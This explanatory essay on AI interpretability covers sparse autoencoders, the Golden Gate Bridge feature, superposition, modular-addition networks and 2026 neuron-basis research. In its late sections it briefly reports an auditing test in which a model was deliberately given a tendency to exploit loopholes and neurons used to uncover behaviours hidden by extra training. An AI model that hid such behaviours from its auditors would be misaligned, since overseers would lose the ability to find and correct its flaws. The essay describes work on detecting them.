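For language models, Welch relies on work published six weeks before his video. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) studied Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized model. A single unit in such a model tends to help represent many unrelated concepts, so they looked instead for directions in the space of activations, which they called features.

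They found them with a sparse autoencoder, a small two-layer network that they trained on activations from the middle of Claude. It learns to rebuild each list of activations *x* as a weighted sum of feature directions:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + f_F d_F

Each *d* is a learned direction, each *f* is the strength of that feature for the current piece of text, and *b* is a constant. Training penalises the rebuilding error and, separately, the total strength of all the features. The second penalty pushes the program towards using few features for each piece of text. Suppose the activations are (3, 4), *b* is zero, and the available directions are (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), all of length 1. The first two can rebuild the list with strengths of 3 and 4, a total of 7. The third can do it alone with a strength of 5, so using it gives a lower penalty. This example has three features in two dimensions,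 and the real autoencoders likewise learn far more features than there are units.

Templeton and colleagues trained three versions, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active on a word fragment, and these accounted for at least 65% of the variation in the activations. In the largest version, about 65% of the features never switched on in a sample of 10 million fragments, which left around 12 million in use.

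One of those features was for the Golden Gate Bridge. Nearly all of its strongest activations were on references to the bridge, with weaker ones on similar bridges and other tourist attractions. It responded to the bridge's name in several languages and to photographs of it, although the autoencoder had learned only from text. According to Anthropic's announcement, the features nearest to it included Alcatraz, the Golden State Warriors and Hitchcock's *Vertigo*, so distance seems to reflect similarity here much as it does in AlexNet's embedding.

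The researchers then held the feature at a high value regardless of the text, and let the rest of the model run on the altered activations. Claude normally said it had no physical form when asked about it, but now it answered, "I am the Golden Gate Bridge". It also brought up the bridge in almost every other conversation, even when it wasn't relevant.

The bridge experiment is stronger evidence than the face detector. Yosinski and colleagues watched a unit respond to faces, but they did not change its activation to see how that affected the network. Changing the bridge feature changed what Claude wrote, so the feature influenced the model's output and was not just a by-product of reading about San Francisco. However, the experiment used an extreme setting, which is a poor guide to what the feature contributes in ordinary use.

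Anthropic called the features it had found a small subset of what the model had learned. Finding a full set with the same technique would have taken far more computing power than training Claude did, and a list of features does not explain how later layers use them. SignalFire's *If we don't understand AI, how can we build it?* describes a later technique that turns a model's internal state into a written description, from which a second model must reconstruct that state.

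## Whether AI stopped being understood in 2012

The answer depends on what "understanding" means. Someone can understand a system's construction (how people built and trained it), its mechanism (what its learned parts compute and how they work together) or its behaviour (what it will do in a given case, before anyone runs it).

Researchers have always understood how AlexNet was built. Krizhevsky and colleagues published the design and the training recipe, and other researchers soon had a nearly identical network to experiment on. Anthropic's *Decomposing Language Models Into Understandable Components* makes the same distinction for language models, where researchers know the arithmetic exactly but not why it leads to the behaviour they see.

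Understanding of behaviour comes in degrees. The Toronto team could predict AlexNet's overall error rate well, because its error rates on validation and test images were nearly identical, but they could not have predicted which photographs it would get wrong. Knowing a network's mechanisms can help with such predictions. For example, researchers used an activation atlas to predict that adding a baseball to a photograph of a whale would make a network label it a shark. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) defines understanding a network's mechanisms as including the ability to predict its behaviour from them.

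### The argument behind the title

Welch doesn't set out an argument for his title, so this is a reconstruction from the comparisons he makes:

1. People designed the programs that won the ImageNet challenge before 2012, and could explain each stage.
2. AlexNet's behaviour came from parameters that it learned from examples.
3. Nobody can read the meaning of 60 million parameters.
4. AI researchers then scaled up this approach until it produced systems like ChatGPT.

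If all this is true, people have not understood the leading AI systems since 2012. The argument only makes sense if "understood" refers to the mechanism inside these systems, because people do understand how these systems are built, and none of the premises is about predicting what they do.

The viewer who objected to the title on the Welch Labs page wrote that hand-built systems were "no simpler to understand (if not harder)", and that when they failed it was very hard to see why. The 2011 winner partly supports this. The score from each half of the system is a sum of 524,288 products. An engineer who wanted to know why it labelled a photograph "strawberry" could sort these products by size and might find that the largest came from the top third of the picture, where patches near cluster 611 varied more than usual in the twelfth of their 64 numbers. That explanation would be correct but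 not very satisfying, because nobody chose cluster 611 or knows what it stands for.

Even so, the engineer can say what each of those numbers measures. Because the score is a plain sum, the engineer can also calculate exactly how much of it came from the top of the picture. AlexNet's scores don't divide up this neatly, because each layer mixes and cuts off the results of the one before. People therefore understood the mechanism of the older programs better, but the difference was one of degree, and it was much smaller for single decisions than for the purpose of each stage.

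AlexNet's behaviour came from learned parameters, but this was not new in 2012. LeNet-5 had learned its kernels in the same way in the 1990s. In that decade researchers were already writing programs to extract rules from trained networks, for example by feeding a network many made-up inputs and fitting a readable decision tree to its outputs. They would not have needed such programs if people could read the weights. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, recalls in *The Urgency of Interpretability* (April 2025) that the conventional wisdom "for decades" was that networks were inscrutable black boxes.

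The best defense of Welch's claim is probably that in 2012 opaque programs became the best ones, and so the ones that mattered. Another viewer made this point as a joke, writing that the moment people stopped understanding AI "also appears to be the moment it started working". One set of notes on the video describes AlexNet as the point where Hinton's team put performance ahead of explainability, but there is little sign that the team made this trade deliberately. They published pictures of the first-layer kernels and looked up which photographs had similar embeddings, so they were curious about what the network had learned.

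Nobody can understand AlexNet by looking at its 60 million parameters, but researchers can find out what a network computes in other ways, such as recording activations, synthesising images, and changing one part to see how the rest changes. With these methods, they now know far more about networks like AlexNet than AlexNet's makers did in 2012. The viewer who disliked the title made the same point, and added that the video itself shows understanding improving.

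This objection is correct about any particular network, but it doesn't settle the matter for AI as a whole, because the networks have also grown. People could learn more every year about how networks work and still understand a shrinking share of what the newest ones do. Whether the title is accurate therefore depends heavily on the scaling that followed AlexNet and on whether interpretability has kept up with it. Amodei thought in 2025 that it had not, and described a race between the two.

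### Why single units are hard to interpret

Welch returned to the subject in Welch Labs' *The Dark Matter of AI [Mechanistic Interpretability]* (2024), published that December. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out a network's computations step by step. The video covers a specific obstacle to this. Many units, or neurons, are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several things with no obvious connection.

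Polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated things, occur in image models as well as language models. The best-known one is in an image model and, according to Astral Codex Ten's *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Notes on the video therefore draw too sharp a contrast between language models, where such neurons are common, and image models, whose neurons they describe as detecting faces or cars cleanly.

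The usual explanation is superposition. If each of 1,000 neurons stood for one concept, the network could represent only 1,000 concepts. It can represent more by giving each concept its own direction in the space of activations, without requiring the directions to be at right angles. For example, two neurons can hold three concepts in the directions (1, 0), (−0.5, 0.87) and (−0.5, −0.87), which are 120 degrees apart. To check for a concept, a later layer multiplies each activation by the matching component of that concept's direction and adds the products. If only the first concept is present, the activations are (1, 0) and the three results are 1, −0.5 and −0.5. A ReLU then replaces the negative results with zero, so only the first concept is detected.

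With the first two concepts present together, the activations are (0.5, 0.87) and the checks give 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each of the two concepts registers at half strength. With all three present, the activations cancel out and all three concepts are lost. The arrangement works well only if the concepts seldom occur together. It also makes the neurons hard to interpret, since all three concepts affect the first neuron's activation.

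The sparse autoencoders that found the Golden Gate Bridge feature are meant to undo this mixing. Welch took the phrase "dark matter" from the interpretability researcher Chris Olah, who uses it for features that researchers have not managed to extract. Amodei thinks that even a small model may contain a billion or more concepts. If so, the about 12 million features in use in Anthropic's largest autoencoder would be about 1% of the total. The billion is a guess, so this percentage is rough at best.

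### A small network that people do understand

A year later, Welch Labs released *The most complex model we actually understand* (2025), about a small network that does modular addition, or clock arithmetic. On a 12-hour clock, five hours after nine o'clock is two o'clock, so 9 + 5 = 2. The network does this kind of addition on a 113-hour clock.

Researchers at OpenAI found that a network learning such sums first memorises its training examples and fails on all others. Much later, it quite suddenly gets the others right too. They reportedly discovered this in 2021, after someone left a model training during a vacation. Neel Nanda and collaborators then worked out what a network of this kind had learned. It places each number *a* on a circle, as a pair of values cos(*wa*) and sin(*wa*), and combines the two inputs using an identity from school trigonometry:

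cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

It then gives each possible answer *c* a score of cos(*w*(*a* + *b* − *c*)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when *c* is correct. On the 12-hour clock, 9 and 5 lie at 270 and 150 degrees. They add up to 420 degrees, which is the same position as 60 degrees, or two o'clock. The answer 2 therefore scores 1, while 3 scores 0.87 and 8 scores −1. On a 113-hour clock, the nearest wrong answers would score 0.998, which is uncomfortably close to 1. The network therefore adds up the scores from several circles, on which the numbers go round at different speeds, and only the correct answer scores 1 on all of them.

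Nanda also tested how much worse the network did, at different points in training, when it could not use one of these speeds. The damage grew smoothly well before the network could do new sums, so the mechanism was forming before it could be seen in the network's answers.

This network is a counterexample to the claim that nobody can find meaning in learned parameters, but it is a very favourable case. There are only 12,769 possible sums, so researchers can check every one, and a correct answer has an exact mathematical definition. Neither is true of photographs. In a review of the work published with *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, Nanda says its main value was to prove that reverse-engineering a network is possible, and that even this one has details the researchers didn't fully understand. Welch disagrees with him about one of those details, which is where the network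 multiplies cosines. Nanda's team located the multiplication in the ReLU units. When Welch explored the network himself, he found more evidence that it happens earlier, in the attention layer, which combines information from the two inputs.

Networks that give the same answers can also reach them differently. *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023) reports that a network with a simpler attention layer, trained on a 59-hour clock, did not use the method above. It averages the two positions on the circle and then doubles the resulting angle, which gives these scores:

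|cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the network less certain when the two inputs are far apart. On a 12-hour clock, 9 and 3 are exactly opposite each other, so their average is the centre of the circle and every answer scores zero. Other circles have to compensate. Someone who checked only which answer scored highest for every input could miss that the two networks' mechanisms differ. This explanation also had a gap, according to *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024), because the earlier researchers had confirmed the doubling step by trying every input but had not explained how the layer does it.

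Near the end of the video, Welch turns to a full-size model, Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic's researchers worked out how it determines where to break a line of text. According to notes on the video, the model represents the number of characters so far as a position on a curve in six dimensions, and rotates that curve to estimate how much room is left. The notes describe this finding as a rare success for a model of that size.

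### How far understanding had come by 2025

Anthropic's main advance of 2025 was circuit tracing, which follows how features activate one another as a model produces an answer. In Amodei's example, someone asks for the capital of the state containing Dallas. The "Dallas" feature triggers a "Texas" feature, and "Texas" and "capital" together trigger "Austin". The model had not simply stored "Dallas" and "Austin" as a pair. Researchers also used the method to see the model planning ahead for a rhyme.

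This is an understanding of how a large commercial model works internally, which nobody had for AlexNet in 2012, but it covers only one question at a time. Amodei wrote that people working by hand had found only a small number of circuits, and that he expected a model to contain millions.

He also describes a test that dealt more directly with a model's behaviour. One team deliberately gave a model a flaw, such as a tendency to exploit loopholes, and several others tried to find it. More than one team succeeded, but only some of them made good use of interpretability tools, so it's not clear how much the tools helped. Amodei's stated goal was for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, a much weaker aim than understanding the whole model.

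Explanations of this kind call for caution, because several standard interpretability methods, including sparse autoencoders, can produce plausible explanations of untrained networks with random parameters. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo et al., 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people and found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. The neuroscientists had made so many comparisons that some were bound to show an effect by chance. The paper recommends testing each finding against explicit alternatives, which seems a reasonable standard for everything in this section.

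### The return to neurons in 2026

In 2026, several groups argued that researchers had given up on single neurons too early. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that tracing a circuit takes no more neurons than sparse-autoencoder features. If so, training an autoencoder may often be unnecessary.

The boldest version came in October from Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata examined neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, treating each neuron's positive and negative activations as separate half-neurons. Roughly 90% of the half-neurons had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2 to 4% remained unexplained. Cammarata attributes much of the apparent muddle to neurons that start with one idea and expand from it during training. One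 neuron, for example, first responded to the letters "iy", later also to "diy", and then to the full phrase "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who hadn't seen that history might well call the neuron polysemantic.

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis and the 90% a preliminary estimate. The estimate depends on what counts as "one thing" and on how many weak activations one includes. An OpenAI project that Cammarata started in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. The models and tools were different, so the increase from 1.7% to 90% can't all come from better understanding.

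Another of Cammarata's results is closer to Welch's video because it concerns InceptionV1, the network behind his posters. Almost none of the neurons in the original network's last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata retrained the network with later design improvements, keeping its size and training data the same, and 99 to 100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. Cammarata now feels able to say "I mostly understand" it. This is probably the strongest evidence against the claim that an image network's learned parameters must stay opaque, although it rests on one researcher's judgement and a modified network.

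If Cammarata is right that superposition explains little, that matters a great deal for AI safety. Olah had said in a talk, *Looking Inside Neural Networks with Mechanistic Interpretability*, that the value of mechanistic interpretability for safety would increasingly "rise or fall" on superposition.

In Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons in another open model, Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Given only a description, a second model could tell passages where the neuron fires from random text with 95% accuracy. A vague or invented description would fail this test. But the descriptions predict when individual neurons fire, not what the whole model will write. Tigges and colleagues also accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

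In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, written as part of a fellowship programme at Anthropic, Shone and Dunlap (2026) reached a similar conclusion in November. They measured what a neuron adds to the model's output rather than what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires for two seemingly unrelated topics, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel, but in both cases it pushes the model towards the word "John". In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, most of which represent something related to the fact.

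All these results are about the mechanism, and mostly about its parts. Someone who knew what each neuron does would still have to work out how a large number of them produce an answer together. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons each of 23 open models must keep per word fragment for its prediction error to rise by no more than 2.9%. From the smallest Gemma 3 model to the largest, the share of neurons fell from 37.9% to 21.5%, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. Even with a perfect one-line description of every neuron, explaining a single word fragment could take hundreds of thousands of lines, and someone would still have to find the short version, if there is one. inneratom-ai has not yet tested the 90% figure.

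Predicting behaviour in unfamiliar situations is harder still. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) points out in reply to Goodfire that such prediction was one of the original reasons for studying mechanisms. Researchers base a neuron's description on the texts they happened to try, but the worrying cases are the ones nobody has tried. More encouragingly, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that neurons helped an auditor discover behaviours that someone had hidden in a model through extra training. However, neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

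Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to understand models completely. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (3 December 2026), Lindsey wrote that the team now concentrates on research likely to help with safety within about 18 months, such as finding out why a model misbehaved. One reason is that models increasingly solve problems without writing out their reasoning, so what they write has become a less reliable guide to what they will do. Lindsey gives the example of Claude Mythos 5.2, which is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning.
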